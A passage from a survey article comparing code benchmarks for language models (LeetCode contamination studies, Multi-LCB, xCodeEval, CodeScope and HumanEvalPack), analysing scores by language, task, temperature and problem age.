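The largest difference in the study was between older and newer problems. ChatGPT's training data ended in September 2021. Liu and colleagues chose 374 problems published before January 1, 2022 and 354 published later, with the same mix of difficulty levels. These are the acceptance rates averaged over the five languages:

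| LeetCode's difficulty level | Published before 2022 | Published from 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 89.8% | 52.5% |
| Medium | 71.0% | 13.9% |
| Hard | 40.1% | 0.7% |
| All | 68.4% | 20.3% |

The 48-point gap is larger than any difference between languages. Contamination is an obvious explanation, because LeetCode solutions are widely available online and ChatGPT could have seen those for the older problems. But the newer problems may also have been harder than older ones with the same LeetCode difficulty label.

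Difficulty doesn't seem to be the main cause, since people seem to have found the newer and older problems about equally hard. On the newer problems, people's submissions had an average acceptance rate of 66% where ChatGPT succeeded and 48% where it failed. On the older problems, the figures were 55% and 47%. Weighted by ChatGPT's success rates, the average is about 52% for both periods. However, people who attempt new problems may be more experienced.

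ChatGPT's solutions also show direct signs of memorization. The researchers compared its solutions to 50 problems with published ones. None was identical, but six of the 125 solutions they checked for older problems (about 5%) differed from a published one only in the names. All six were for easy or medium problems, where two programmers might well write the same code independently.

ChatGPT sometimes used the function name from an old problem in its solution to a new one, which is stronger evidence of memorization. For instance, when the prompt specified `makeSimilar`, it wrote `minOperations`, the name from a problem that predates the cutoff. This shows that it remembered details of LeetCode problems, but not how often it produced a correct answer from memory.

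Liu and colleagues had two graduate students examine 142 pairs of old and new problems that LeetCode lists as similar. The students found no new problem that was just a reworded old one. The newer set is therefore a good test of unfamiliar problems, though the two sets may differ in difficulty.

Contamination probably explains much of the gap, but how much can't be determined from this study, because a single model has only one cutoff and anything else that changed around that time could also have affected its score. Scores fall in the same way on Codeforces problems, which the next section covers.

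### Dating problems with LiveCodeBench and Multi-LCB

Testing several models with different cutoffs can help separate the two causes. If newer problems are harder, every model's score should start to fall at the same time. If contamination is responsible, each model should do worse on problems published after its own cutoff.

LiveCodeBench, a Python benchmark from 2024, keeps adding problems from LeetCode, AtCoder and Codeforces and records when each one appeared, so an evaluator can test a model only on problems published after its training data ends. *Multi-LCB* (Ivanova, Zadorozhny and colleagues, June 2026) extended it to 12 languages: Python, C++, C#, Java, Rust, Go, TypeScript, JavaScript, Ruby, PHP, Kotlin and Scala.

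For all models and languages, scores on Multi-LCB are lower on newer problems. The paper's main text attributes this to contamination of the older problems, while an appendix also suggests that the problems became harder. The published results contain evidence for both explanations.

These are Python pass@1 scores for two periods, the second of which is the last part of the first:

| Model | Approximate training cutoff | July 2024–May 2025 | February–May 2025 |
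|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder-33B | August 2023 | 17.5% | 17.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | March 2024 | 27.4% | 27.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | October 2024 | 63.4% | 57.6% |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | October 2024 | 65.8% | 58.9% |

All the problems in both periods were new to the first two models, and their scores hardly changed. The Qwen3 models' training data could have included some problems from the longer period, and these models did worse on the later problems. All nine Qwen3 models with an October 2024 cutoff declined, by 1.7 to 6.9 points. Contamination would produce this pattern, but the evidence isn't conclusive. The older models are much weaker and probably solved mostly easy problems, so their scores might not have fallen even if the hard problems became harder.

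DeepSeek-Coder's scores also suggest that the problems became harder. It scored 22.4% on the whole benchmark, which goes back to 2023, but 17.5% on the problems from July 2024 onwards. Only the earliest problems could have been in its training data, so contamination is unlikely to explain the entire drop.

### How Multi-LCB converts the problems

Multi-LCB doesn't need MultiPL-E's separate compilers because each solution must be a complete program that reads its input as text and prints the result. AtCoder and Codeforces problems already use this format, so only the LeetCode problems need converting.

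One LeetCode problem, for example, calls a function with the list `enemyEnergies = [3, 2, 2]` and the number `currentEnergy = 2`, and expects the result 3. In Multi-LCB, the program receives this input and must print 3:

```text
3 2 2
2
```

Spaces separate the items in a list. A table begins with a line giving the number of rows, and the rows follow. The same input and expected output work in every language, and only the language named in the prompt changes. Ivanova and colleagues inspected about 500 problems by hand and found none whose meaning depended on the language.

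The conversion may make the problems slightly harder. The researchers compared their Python results with 17 published LiveCodeBench scores and got a lower score in 16 cases, usually by a few points but once by 8.6. Different model settings could also explain the lower scores. The converted problems also require a program to read its input correctly, which takes more code in Java, C# and Go than in Python. Runtime errors were far more frequent in those three languages.

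### Scores in Python and eleven other languages

Ivanova and colleagues tested 24 open models on the problems from February to May 2025. They gave no examples of solved problems, used a temperature of 0.2 and averaged pass@1 over ten runs. Here are the results for five of the models in some of the languages:

| Model | Python | C++ | Java | Go | Rust | C# | Scala | Average of all 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
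| GPT-OSS-120B (2025) | 71.1% | 72.3% | 70.4% | 69.9% | 70.5% | 57.3% | 54.1% | 67.8% |
| Qwen3-235B Thinking (2025) | 74.0% | 75.8% | 73.9% | 56.7% | 47.7% | 66.5% | 57.6% | 64.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 (2025) | 66.3% | 68.0% | 67.8% | 55.0% | 63.1% | 61.6% | 62.3% | 63.1% |
| OpenReasoning-Nemotron-32B (2025) | 64.4% | 44.2% | 40.8% | 11.5% | 2.8% | 29.9% | 6.0% | 22.7% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-33B (2023) | 17.2% | 16.2% | 18.5% | 12.4% | 2.6% | 17.1% | 12.2% | 13.3% |

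The top models solved about 70% of these recent problems in Python. In 2023, ChatGPT solved 24% of the newer LeetCode problems in Python, although the two sets aren't equally difficult. Multi-LCB includes no models from 2026 and no closed ones, so its scores don't show what the strongest current systems can do.

The 24 models averaged 48.2% in Python, their best language, about 44% in C++ and Java, and below 29% in Scala. But the top three models did at least as well in C++ as in Python. Their leads of one or two points in C++ are too small to mean much, since the percentages imply that this period has only 131 problems.

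A good Python score still doesn't reliably predict how well a model will do in other languages. OpenReasoning-Nemotron came within two points of DeepSeek-R1 in Python, but solved only 2.8% of the problems in Rust, while DeepSeek-R1 solved 63.1%. The researchers attribute the gap in Rust to a lack of explicit training in multiple languages.

Qwen2.5-Coder-32B scored 28.8% in TypeScript and 6.3% in JavaScript, even though TypeScript is essentially JavaScript with types added. Such a large difference suggests a problem with the form of the answers or the way the benchmark ran them, rather than a lack of programming skill.

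Old software may also have lowered some scores. GPT-OSS scored between 66% and 72% in every language except C# and Scala. An appendix to the paper lists Scala 2.11.8, from 2016, and Mono, an older system for running C#. Code written for newer versions may not run on these. With ten attempts per problem, GPT-OSS solved 84% of the problems in both C# and Scala, close to its 87% in Python, but it often failed on a single try.

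Ivanova and colleagues give August 5, 2025 as the approximate training cutoff for GPT-OSS, the model with the highest average score. All the test problems had appeared before then, so if that date were correct, choosing recent problems would not have protected against contamination for this model. But OpenAI released GPT-OSS that same day, so its training data probably ended earlier.

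## xCodeEval: contest problems in eleven languages

A year before LiveCodeBench, Khan, Bari and colleagues (2023) built *XCODEEVAL*, a much larger benchmark with 25 million submissions to 7,514 problems from the contest site Codeforces. It tests synthesis and repair by running code in eleven languages. The synthesis problems are the same in every language, but each language has its own set of bugs to repair, so ChatGPT's scores can be compared between languages only for synthesis.

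### The data and the seven tasks

The problems appeared between February 2010 and November 2022. They have about 50 tests each on average, and nearly all have a difficulty rating between 800 and 3,500. Khan and colleagues set aside problems for validation and testing, choosing only those with a complete set of tests. CodeContests, an earlier collection of contest problems, had no hidden tests for 44 of its 165 test problems.

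| Task | What the model must do | Languages | Validation examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tag classification | Name the algorithms that a program uses | 11 | 18,696 |
| Code compilation | Predict whether a program compiles | 11 | 6,394 |
| Program synthesis | Write a program from a problem description | 11 | 106 |
| Program repair | Correct a faulty program | 11 | 5,068 |
| Code translation | Rewrite a program in another language | 11 | 7,034 |
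| Text-to-code retrieval | Find a working program for a description | 17 | 2,780 |
| Code-to-code retrieval | Find a working program that solves the same problem as a given one | 17 | 2,335 |

xCodeEval has no explanation task. The compilation task comes closest to testing whether a model can read code without changing it, and ChatGPT did poorly on it. Half of the programs compile, so guessing would give 50%. ChatGPT averaged 63.3%, with only 53.0% in Java and 54.3% in Rust.

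### ExecEval and its six outcomes

Khan and colleagues also released ExecEval, the engine that runs the programs. It supports 44 versions of compilers and interpreters. As in Multi-LCB, programs read and print text, so the same tests work in all eleven languages. ExecEval runs each program in a sandbox with no network access and reports one of six outcomes:

- Compilation error: the program doesn't compile, or the interpreter rejects its syntax.
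- Runtime error: the program crashes, for example by dividing by zero.
- Memory limit exceeded: the program uses too much memory.
- Time limit exceeded: the program takes too long.
- Wrong answer: the program finishes but prints the wrong result.
- Passed: the program passes all the tests.

By default, ExecEval stops testing a program when it fails a test. Khan and colleagues needed about 12 minutes to check 23,320 programs this way, and more than two hours when they ran every test.

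### What the model sees

In synthesis, the model receives a description of the problem, the format of the input and output, and a few sample cases. Here is an invented problem in the same form, much easier than most on Codeforces:

```text
A teacher needs one pen for each of n students.
The shop sells pens only in packs of a.
How many packs must the teacher buy?
```

Input: two whole numbers, n and a
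Output: the number of packs

Sample input:  10 3
Sample output: 4
```

In repair, the model receives the same information and a faulty program that someone submitted to the contest, such as this one:

```python
n, a = map(int, input().split())
print(n // a + 1)
```

The `//` operator divides and drops the remainder. For 10 students and packs of 3, the program computes 3 + 1 and prints 4, which matches the sample. For 9 students it also prints 4, although three packs are enough. Replacing the formula with `(n + a - 1) // a` fixes the bug.

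The sample doesn't reveal the mistake, so the model has to find it by comparing the program with the description. Sobania and colleagues left descriptions out on QuixBugs. Including one makes repair easier, but it also lets the model ignore the faulty program and solve the problem from scratch. ExecEval counts that as a repair, because it accepts any program that passes the tests.

To collect the bugs, Khan and colleagues looked for participants who had submitted both faulty and accepted programs for the same problem. They paired each accepted program with the most similar faulty one that the same person had submitted earlier, which favours faulty programs that were nearly correct.

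### ChatGPT's scores by language

Khan and colleagues tested gpt-3.5-turbo, the model behind ChatGPT, in its March 2023 version. They drew 20 answers per synthesis problem and 10 per bug at a temperature of about 0.32. These are the pass@5 scores on the validation set:

| Language | Synthesis | Repair | Number of bugs |
|---|---|---|---|
| JavaScript | 28.6% | 86.1% | 183 |
| Rust | 28.2% | 69.0% | 205 |
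| Go | 30.6% | 66.0% | 294 |
| PHP | 32.1% | 64.2% | 191 |
| Kotlin | 27.4% | 62.5% | 313 |
| Ruby | 29.7% | 60.4% | 343 |
| C# | 30.8% | 53.4% | 739 |
| C | 31.2% | 44.3% | 733 |
| Python | 29.8% | 37.9% | 710 |
| Java | 31.5% | 33.2% | 716 |
| C++ | 35.4% | 28.9% | 641 |
| **Average** | **30.5%** | **55.1%** | |

The synthesis test uses the same 106 problems in all eleven languages. Ten of the eleven scores lie within five points of one another, and only C++ stands out a little. With so few problems, each score has a standard error of up to about 4.5 points. Comparisons between languages are somewhat more precise because the problems are shared, but the results still give little reason to rank the languages.

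The repair scores vary far more between languages, with a gap of 57 points between JavaScript and C++. Khan and colleagues note that ChatGPT often repaired code well in languages where it had been weaker at synthesis. They suggest that repair is easier because the model doesn't have to write a whole program. That may be true, but these scores are poor evidence for it because the two tasks use different sets of problems.

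ChatGPT scored lower on repair than on synthesis in C++, even though a repair prompt contains everything in a synthesis prompt plus a nearly correct program. Either the faulty programs misled ChatGPT or the C++ bugs came from harder problems.

The pattern across languages also suggests that the bug sets differ in difficulty. ChatGPT scored above 60% in all six languages with fewer than 350 bugs and below 54% in all five with more than 600. Strong competitors, who attempt harder problems, usually choose C++, and this probably affects which bugs end up in its set.

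Repair scores can depend heavily on problem difficulty. In *Collaborative Agents for Automated Program Repair in Ruby*, Akbarpour, Benis and colleagues (2025) tested a small open model on xCodeEval's 343 Ruby bugs. The model repaired more than five-sixths of the bugs from problems rated below 1,200, about half of those from problems rated 1,200 to 1,400, and very few of those from problems rated above 1,600. A language whose bugs come from slightly harder problems could therefore score tens of points lower.

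But difficulty can't explain the whole ranking, because a later model's ranking on the same 5,068 bugs was very different. Luo, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking LLM Repair Capabilities Through Cross-Language Translation and Multi-Agent Refinement*, tested DeepSeek-V3, an open model from late 2024. With ten attempts per bug, it scored 89.0% in Python and 65.6% in Rust, whereas ChatGPT had scored 37.9% and 69.0% with five attempts.

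Luo and colleagues attribute DeepSeek-V3's weakness in Rust to a shortage of Rust code in training data. That shortage doesn't explain why the much older ChatGPT scored higher with half as many attempts. Differences in prompts, compiler settings or how the researchers extracted the code seem more likely explanations. The ranking of languages by repair score depends on the bugs, the model and probably the test setup, and xCodeEval alone can't separate their effects.

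The 55.1% average gives every language equal weight, so the 183 JavaScript bugs count as much as the 739 in C#. Weighting each bug equally instead gives about 48%.

### Twenty temperatures or one

Before settling on a temperature of 0.32, Khan and colleagues ran the synthesis test with one answer at each of 20 temperatures from 0 to 2. They then calculated pass@5 from those 20 answers. Some languages did much worse this way, and others did better:

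| Language | 20 temperatures | Fixed at 0.32 |
|---|---|---|
| Rust | 10.3% | 28.2% |
| JavaScript | 22.7% | 28.6% |
| C | 25.4% | 31.2% |
| C++ | 31.4% | 35.4% |
| Ruby | 33.7% | 29.7% |
| Python | 34.0% | 29.8% |
| **Average of all 11** | **27.8%** | **30.5%** |

Half of the 20 sampling temperatures are above 1, which gives unlikely tokens a higher probability than the model assigned them. A single bad token can break a program, and Khan and colleagues found that fewer programs worked as the temperature rose.

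How much this lowers pass@5 depends on how reliably the model solves a problem. Suppose every answer at a temperature above 1 fails. If the model always solves a problem at lower temperatures, 10 of its 20 answers pass, and the pass@k formula gives 98%, compared with 100% at a fixed low temperature. If the model solves the problem only one time in ten at lower temperatures, its expected pass@5 falls from 41% to 23%.

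Spreading the temperatures therefore lowers scores most where the model succeeds only occasionally. It may have succeeded only occasionally in Rust, whose compiler is also strict. But strict compilers can't explain every loss, because JavaScript needs no separate compilation step and still lost about six points. The gains in Python and Ruby may come from the greater variety of answers, or they may be noise.

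The choice of temperatures also changes the ranking of languages. Python came first with 20 temperatures and seventh at 0.32, where it led Rust by less than two points. Only the results from 20 temperatures fit Khan and colleagues' statement that ChatGPT did well in popular languages and poorly in rare ones such as Rust.

The fixed temperature also affects the results. Khan and colleagues chose 0.32 because it produced the most passing answers in the synthesis test, then used it for repair and translation. They acknowledge that searching for the best temperature for each task would have been better but more expensive. A different temperature could be best for repair or for a particular language.

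### Open models and newer problems

The open models of 2023 solved almost none of the synthesis problems. The instruction-tuned CodeLlama averaged 3.8% at pass@5 with 13 billion parameters and 1.3% with 7 billion. A 3-billion-parameter StarCoder model that Khan and colleagues trained on xCodeEval's training data scored 2.3%.

The xCodeEval paper concludes that the training data can make up for a model's smaller size. But on 106 problems, the trained model's lead over the 7-billion-parameter CodeLlama is only about one problem per language. Scores this low are weak evidence of which model is better, and the main finding is that all three models were far behind ChatGPT.

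ChatGPT's scores fell sharply on harder problems and also fell on problems published after its September 2021 training cutoff. Khan and colleagues treat the second drop as a sign of contamination, although OpenAI had reported none on Codeforces problems. As with LeetCode, the newer problems may also have been harder.

The test for contamination is weak because only the last 14 months of almost 13 years of problems came after ChatGPT's training cutoff. Khan and colleagues also measured the fall in performance only in C++. They note that xCodeEval can reveal contamination only if enough of its problems are newer than a model's training data. It has no such problems for models trained since 2023.

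### Known flaws and CodeScope

Khan and colleagues list other limits. All the data comes from a single website, and some languages have far more of it than others. Contest programs usually lack the separate functions and docstrings of well-organised software, so a high score is weak evidence that a model can maintain a large project. Nobody checked the whole dataset by hand, although automated tools removed about two million samples containing sensitive details.

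Yan and colleagues found further problems when they built CodeScope later in 2023. Some of xCodeEval's problem descriptions contain Russian text, and some of its tests disagree with what the programs print. The data also includes "cheat codes", invalid programs that users had submitted to the site. A wrong expected output can make a correct answer fail, but Yan and colleagues don't report how many tests are wrong, so the effect on the scores is unknown.

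CodeScope also takes its synthesis and repair problems from Codeforces. It extends ExecEval to 14 languages. The benchmark has 803 synthesis examples and 746 repair examples, or a little over 50 per language for each task. Yan and colleagues divide the problems in each language into an easy group, rated from 800 to just below 1,600, and a hard group, rated from 1,600 to just below 2,800.

Reporting the two groups separately makes language comparisons fairer, because a single score could hide the effect of an unusually large share of hard problems in one language. But each group still covers a wide range of difficulty. In the Ruby tests by Akbarpour and colleagues, success fell from more than 80% to well under 50% within CodeScope's easy range.

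CodeScope covers more kinds of tasks than xCodeEval, including code review, writing tests and making programs faster. It leaves out retrieval because Yan and colleagues consider it unsuitable for language models without a large and reliable library of code to search.

### xCodeEval in 2025 and 2026

Researchers now use xCodeEval mainly to test new ways of prompting or training models, often on repair in less common languages. The resulting scores are much higher than those from 2023, but the methods usually allow many attempts.

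Luo and colleagues introduced LANTERN, which translates a program that the model can't fix into another language, repairs it there and translates it back. Translation can itself remove some bugs, such as a missing semicolon in C, which doesn't matter in Python. LANTERN raised DeepSeek-V3's pass@10 in Rust by 22 points, to about 88%.

Most of that gain didn't require translation. ChatRepair, which keeps revising the program in its original language, raised the Rust score by 18 points. LANTERN outscored ChatRepair by about five points in Go and Kotlin and seven in PHP, so translation seems to help, but by less than the full gain.

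Akbarpour and colleagues concentrated on Ruby. In their system, RAMP, a model proposes a cause for the bug, writes its own tests, and revises the program for up to 11 rounds. On a sample of only 34 bugs, RAMP with the 6.7-billion-parameter DeepSeek-Coder scored 67.0%, compared with 61.7% for LANTERN and 24.1% for a simple request. RAMP's lead over LANTERN is therefore about two bugs. On all 343 Ruby bugs, RAMP scored 66.5%.

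Akbarpour and colleagues call this score pass@1, but it includes every bug for which any round produced a working program. The model's own tests were also a poor guide to when to stop. In the first round, the correct reference program failed these tests for 331 of the 343 bugs. RAMP therefore kept revising many programs that already worked, and sometimes broke them again. A user who took only the last version would sometimes get a faulty program for a bug counted as repaired.

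Training can also improve repair in less common languages. In *HELO-APR*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) first trained CodeLlama on 10,000 C++ repairs and then gave it Ruby bugs to fix. Almost a third of its first answers were valid C++ instead of Ruby. They then translated C++ bugs and their fixes into Ruby and Rust, and also trained models on the translations.

On xCodeEval's Ruby and Rust bugs, this raised DeepSeek-Coder's pass@1 from 31.2% to 48.7%, and that of the 7-billion-parameter CodeLlama from 1.7% to 12.0%. The share of CodeLlama's answers that compiled rose from 50% to 92%, but most still failed the tests, so its main weakness had shifted from syntax to finding a correct fix.

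Synthesis scores vary just as widely. *CollabCoder* (2026) reports that GPT-4o mini solved 50 of the 106 validation problems (47.2% at pass@1) using a method in which the model revises both its plan and its code. This method solved roughly five to seven more problems than two earlier methods did with the same model.

In *SpecCoder*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to write out a problem's requirements before coding. The model solved 14.7% of the xCodeEval problems on the first attempt (pass@1), but its programs passed an average of 32.4% of the tests for each problem, so many of the failed programs handled some inputs correctly, which pass@1 doesn't measure. None of these studies tested the strongest models of 2026.

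The collection is also useful for purposes other than scoring models, because so many people solved the same problems in different languages. *Rethinking Pivot Programming Languages in Code Language Models* (2026) uses it to study how models represent equivalent programs. The study takes 961 problems with accepted solutions in at least seven languages and keeps the shortest working solution in each language. All 961 have a C++ solution, but only 369 have one in Ruby.

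## HumanEvalPack: repair, explanation and synthesis of the same 164 functions

xCodeEval uses different problems for repair and synthesis, so comparing ChatGPT's scores on the two tasks is of little use in judging which is harder for it. Muennighoff and colleagues addressed this in August 2023 with HumanEvalPack, which turns each of HumanEval's 164 functions into a synthesis, a repair and an explanation problem in six languages. GPT-4 averaged 78.3% on synthesis, 52.1% on explanation and 47.8% on repair. Much of the difference in scores comes from the prompts, which give the model different information about the function in each task.

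### One set of functions, three tasks

Muennighoff and colleagues started from the five languages of HumanEval-X (Python, JavaScript, Java, Go and C++) and added Rust. They avoided automatic translation because it introduces errors and usually covers only the prompts and tests, while repair and explanation also need a correct solution in each language to plant a bug in or to describe.

One member of the team added a bug by hand to every solution, for 984 bugs in all. The faulty code still runs but fails at least one test. Each function has the same kind of bug in all six languages, although in a few cases it affects a different part of the solution because the solutions aren't exactly parallel.

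All three tasks use execution-based scoring. For explanation, the model has to rebuild the function from its own description, and the tests then check the result. The researchers drew 20 answers per problem at temperature 0.2 to estimate pass@1, but only one answer from GPT-4, to save money. These are the averages over the six languages:

| Model | Repair | Explanation | Synthesis |
|---|---|---|---|
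| GPT-4 | 47.8% | 52.1% | 78.3% |
| WizardCoder | 25.7% | 27.5% | 40.1% |
| OctoCoder | 27.0% | 24.5% | 35.5% |
| StarCoder | 13.4% | 0% | 27.6% |

OctoCoder is a version of StarCoder that the HumanEvalPack team trained to follow instructions. The team disqualified StarCoder itself from the explanation task, setting its score to zero in every language, after reading its first ten Python answers and finding code instead of descriptions.

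Muennighoff and colleagues describe synthesis as the easiest task for every model they tested, but their results include one exception. BLOOMZ, a 176-billion-parameter model trained mainly on ordinary text, scored 11.5% on synthesis and slightly more on repair.

### Comparing languages with the same bugs

GPT-4's repair scores ranged from 43.3% in Rust to 50.6% in Go. With one answer to each of 164 bugs, a score near 50% has a standard error of about four points, so these results don't show that GPT-4 repaired code better in one language than in another. On xCodeEval, where each language has its own set of bugs, ChatGPT's repair scores spanned 57 points. This contrast supports the suspicion that xCodeEval's bug sets differ in difficulty, although the two tests used different models.

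The smaller models were clearly weaker at repairing Rust than Python. WizardCoder repaired 31.8% of the bugs in Python and 13.0% in Rust, while OctoCoder repaired 30.4% and 16.5%. Both models are versions of StarCoder, whose training data was only 1.2% Rust.

### Errors in the averages and four scores for GPT-4

Some of the printed averages don't match the scores beside them. For StarChat-β, another chat version of StarCoder, the paper gives an average repair score of 11.2%, but the model's six scores average 15.0%. The correct average puts StarChat-β ahead of BLOOMZ, StarCoder and CodeGeeX2, an open model with six billion parameters, instead of behind all three. BLOOMZ's repair average should also be 12.7% instead of 12.5%.

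GPT-4's synthesis score is also uncertain because published results differ. Muennighoff and colleagues measured 86.6% on the Python problems but note that OpenAI originally reported 67% and that Bubeck and colleagues later found 81%. They suggest that OpenAI may have improved the model, that GPT-4 may have been trained on HumanEval, or that the prompts and evaluation differed slightly.

The HumanEvalPack paper also gives another figure for GPT-4's Python synthesis score. To justify drawing only one answer from the model, it reports that switching from 20 answers to one changed the score from 75.0% to 75.2%. It doesn't explain why this is more than 11 points below the 86.6% in its main results. Perhaps the comparison used an earlier prompt or version of the model.

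These scores span almost 20 points, although they are all for a model with the same name on the same 164 problems. A claim that some model beats GPT-4 on HumanEval therefore depends on which GPT-4 score the model is compared with.

### Which bugs were hardest to repair

The researchers sorted the bugs into six kinds. The table gives the number of each kind per language and the repair scores in Python:

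| Kind of bug | Example | Bugs | OctoCoder | WizardCoder | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing code | Leaves out `abs` | 33 | 24.4% | 31.2% | 45.5% |
| Excess code | Adds 1 to a correct result | 31 | 16.9% | 11.0% | 38.7% |
| Wrong value | Starts a product at 0 instead of 1 | 44 | 34.7% | 45.1% | 50.0% |
| Wrong operator | Checks whether a balance equals 0 instead of whether it is below 0 | 25 | 42.0% | 34.4% | 56.0% |
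| Wrong variable | Divides by the mean instead of the number of items | 23 | 33.7% | 30.4% | 43.5% |
| Wrong function | Calls `lower()` where another function belongs | 8 | 37.5% | 37.5% | 50.0% |

All three models did worst on bugs that require removing code. The difference is large for WizardCoder, which repaired wrong values about four times as often as excess code. It is small for GPT-4, which repaired 12 of the 31 excess-code bugs, compared with the 14 to 15 expected from its overall repair rate. The finding is therefore well supported for the open models but only suggestive for GPT-4.

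Muennighoff and colleagues found that one common failure was for models to return the faulty function unchanged. In one Python problem, a list of planets contains "Jupyter" instead of "Jupiter". WizardCoder copied the misspelling, and OctoCoder corrected it in only one of 20 answers.

The other failure was to repair the bug but introduce new ones. The function `rounded_avg` should average the whole numbers from n to m, round the result and return it in binary. The faulty version divides by `m - n` instead of `m - n + 1`. GPT-4 found this mistake, but it also made the function return −1 when n equals m and removed the prefix `0b` from the result. The tests in its prompt contradicted both changes.

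### Repair with tests or with a docstring

The standard repair prompt leaves out the docstring, so the model has to work out the function's purpose from its name, its code and the tests. This can be difficult even when the code is very short:

```python
def car_race_collision(n):
    return n**3
```

To pass the tests, the function must return 4 for n = 2, 9 for n = 3 and 16 for n = 4, so it should return the square of n instead of the cube. The missing docstring describes n cars driving towards n others and says that the function should return the number of collisions. GPT-4 replied that the function seemed to work and asked what it was supposed to do. OctoCoder changed the exponent from 3 to 2 in six of its 20 answers.

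Muennighoff and colleagues also tried a version of the task that replaces the tests with the docstring. GPT-4's average rose from 47.8% to 80.7%. As with xCodeEval's problem descriptions, the docstring lets a model ignore the faulty code and write the function from scratch. The synthesis scores make it possible to estimate how much the faulty code helped:

| Model | Docstring only (synthesis) | Faulty code and tests | Faulty code and docstring |
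|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 78.3% | 47.8% | 80.7% |
| OctoCoder | 35.5% | 27.0% | 48.7% |

GPT-4 gained only 2.4 points from seeing the faulty code along with the docstring. It may have mostly written the functions from scratch, or the code may have helped it on some problems and misled it on others. Its largest gain was in Go, from 72.6% to 81.1%. One of its failed Go answers in the synthesis task didn't compile because it imported an unused package. Faulty code that already compiles could help a model avoid such errors.

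OctoCoder gained 13 points from the faulty code. This makes sense for a weaker model, because apart from one planted bug, each function is a correct solution that the model might not have been able to write.

Repair with a docstring is close to a second synthesis test for a strong model, while for a weaker one it tests a mixture of synthesis and debugging. Repair with tests isolates debugging better, but it also measures how well a model can infer a function's purpose from examples. GPT-4 scored 78.3% on synthesis and 47.8% on repair with tests, but the repair prompt leaves out the docstring, which is the clearest statement of what the function should do, so the drop doesn't show that finding a bug is harder than writing a function.

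GPT-4 wrote 86.6% of the Python functions from their docstrings but repaired only 47.0% of them. Many of the function names are distinctive enough to identify the published Python solutions, so GPT-4 could have recalled them, but the low repair score suggests that it wasn't simply doing that.

### Scoring an explanation by rebuilding the code

CodeXGLUE compares an explanation with a reference text. HumanEvalPack instead tests whether the explanation contains enough information to recreate the function, in four steps:

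1. The model receives a correct function without its docstring and a request to describe it within a character limit. The limit is the length of the original docstring.
2. The researchers cut off anything beyond the limit. They also delete any stretch of 20 or more characters that matches the solution, so that the model can't pass the code along as its description.
3. In a new conversation, the same model receives its description and the function's header, and must write the function.
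4. The tests run on the new function.

GPT-4 described `truncate_number`, whose body is `return number % 1.0`, as returning the fractional part of a number by using the modulus operator with 1.0. From this description, it wrote identical code.

Descriptions often failed because they left something out. BLOOMZ had up to 218 characters to describe a JavaScript function that lists the even digits between two numbers. It wrote "Generate a list of integers from a to b". From this description, it then produced a function that lists every integer in the range, including odd ones.

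StarChat-β introduced one C++ function as the solution to a LeetCode problem that doesn't exist, then listed the libraries in the code. It reached the 296-character limit before describing what the function does. According to Muennighoff and colleagues, the models showed no sign of tracking how many characters they had written.

HumanEvalExplain scores a description by whether the model can use it to regenerate working code, so it accepts any wording and needs no reference explanation. It also penalises vague descriptions, which can score well on similarity metrics. But the final score depends on the model's ability to write code as well as explain it.

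### How much of the explanation score is synthesis?

Suppose that a model's descriptions were as useful to it as the original docstrings. Its explanation score would then roughly equal its synthesis score. Dividing the first by the second gives a rough idea of how much information the descriptions lose:

| Model | Explanation | Synthesis | Explanation divided by synthesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 52.1% | 78.3% | 0.67 |
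| WizardCoder | 27.5% | 40.1% | 0.69 |
| OctoCoder | 24.5% | 35.5% | 0.69 |
| StarChat-β | 20.1% | 26.3% | 0.76 |

GPT-4 scores about twice as high as OctoCoder on both explanation and synthesis, so the two models could explain code equally well and differ only in how well they write it.

They don't prove this, because the ratio is also flawed. A weak model can rebuild only the easier functions, which are probably also easier to describe, while GPT-4's ratio covers many harder ones. This could explain why StarChat-β has the highest ratio despite its rambling descriptions. A description can also be more helpful than a docstring, since it can reveal the algorithm. A fairer test would give every model's descriptions to the same strong model to rebuild the functions from.

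The header is another source of information, since it gives the function's name and usually the types of its arguments. A name such as `truncate_number` suggests what the function does. Muennighoff and colleagues don't report how often a model succeeds with the header and an empty description, so the share of the score that comes from the header is unknown.

The filter for copied code can also miss short solutions. The shortest Python solution has 16 characters, so a description could include all of it without triggering the 20-character rule.

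A description that lets a model rebuild the code may still be of little use to a person. OctoCoder passed the explanation test on a Go function, `FruitDistribution`, by listing its operations in order: splitting a string, converting the pieces to numbers and subtracting each from n. A programmer could already see these steps by reading the code. The description doesn't mention that the function counts the mangoes in a basket that also contains apples and oranges, though OctoCoder could hardly have included this, since it isn't apparent from the code.

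### BLEU and METEOR on the same explanations

To compare their method with similarity scoring, Muennighoff and colleagues scored OctoCoder's explanations with BLEU and METEOR, using the original docstrings as references. BLEU-1 is the version that counts only single words:

| Score | Python | JavaScript | Java | Go | C++ | Rust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| pass@1 (%) | 35.1 | 24.5 | 27.3 | 21.1 | 24.1 | 14.8 |
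| BLEU-1 | 7.1 | 7.0 | 6.3 | 6.1 | 6.4 | 8.1 |
| METEOR | 7.8 | 7.6 | 7.2 | 7.4 | 7.0 | 9.4 |

Rust has the highest BLEU-1 and METEOR scores but the lowest pass@1. The researchers attribute its high similarity scores to its docstrings, which omit the example calls included in the other five languages. A description in plain English is unlikely to match those calls, and without them a larger share of the reference is ordinary prose.

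Rust's low pass@1 on the explanation task doesn't show that the Rust explanations were the worst. OctoCoder also had its lowest synthesis score in Rust (23.4%), so it may have described the functions adequately and then failed to write the code. The character limit may also have contributed, because Rust docstrings average 231 characters and those in the other languages at least 352. A limit based on the Rust docstring would leave much less room for an explanation.

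Similarity scores depend on how the reference is written, and pass@1 also depends on the model's proficiency in the programming language, so neither isolates the ability to explain code across languages.

The similarity scores are also very low. BLEU scores for runs of two or more words were 0.0 in every language, even using the best of 20 explanations for each function. This is surprising, because two English descriptions of the same function often share a pair of words such as "list of". The scoring method may be partly responsible.

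Szalontai and colleagues list a BLEU score of 21 on CodeXGLUE for CodeLlama and an average of 28.2% on HumanEvalPack for the instruction-tuned version of the same size. The two numbers are not comparable, because the second is the share of functions that the model rebuilt correctly rather than a BLEU score.

### StarCoder's hidden abilities

StarCoder scores poorly on repair and fails at explanation in the main results, largely because of the prompt. It is a base model, but it received the same instructions as the other models.

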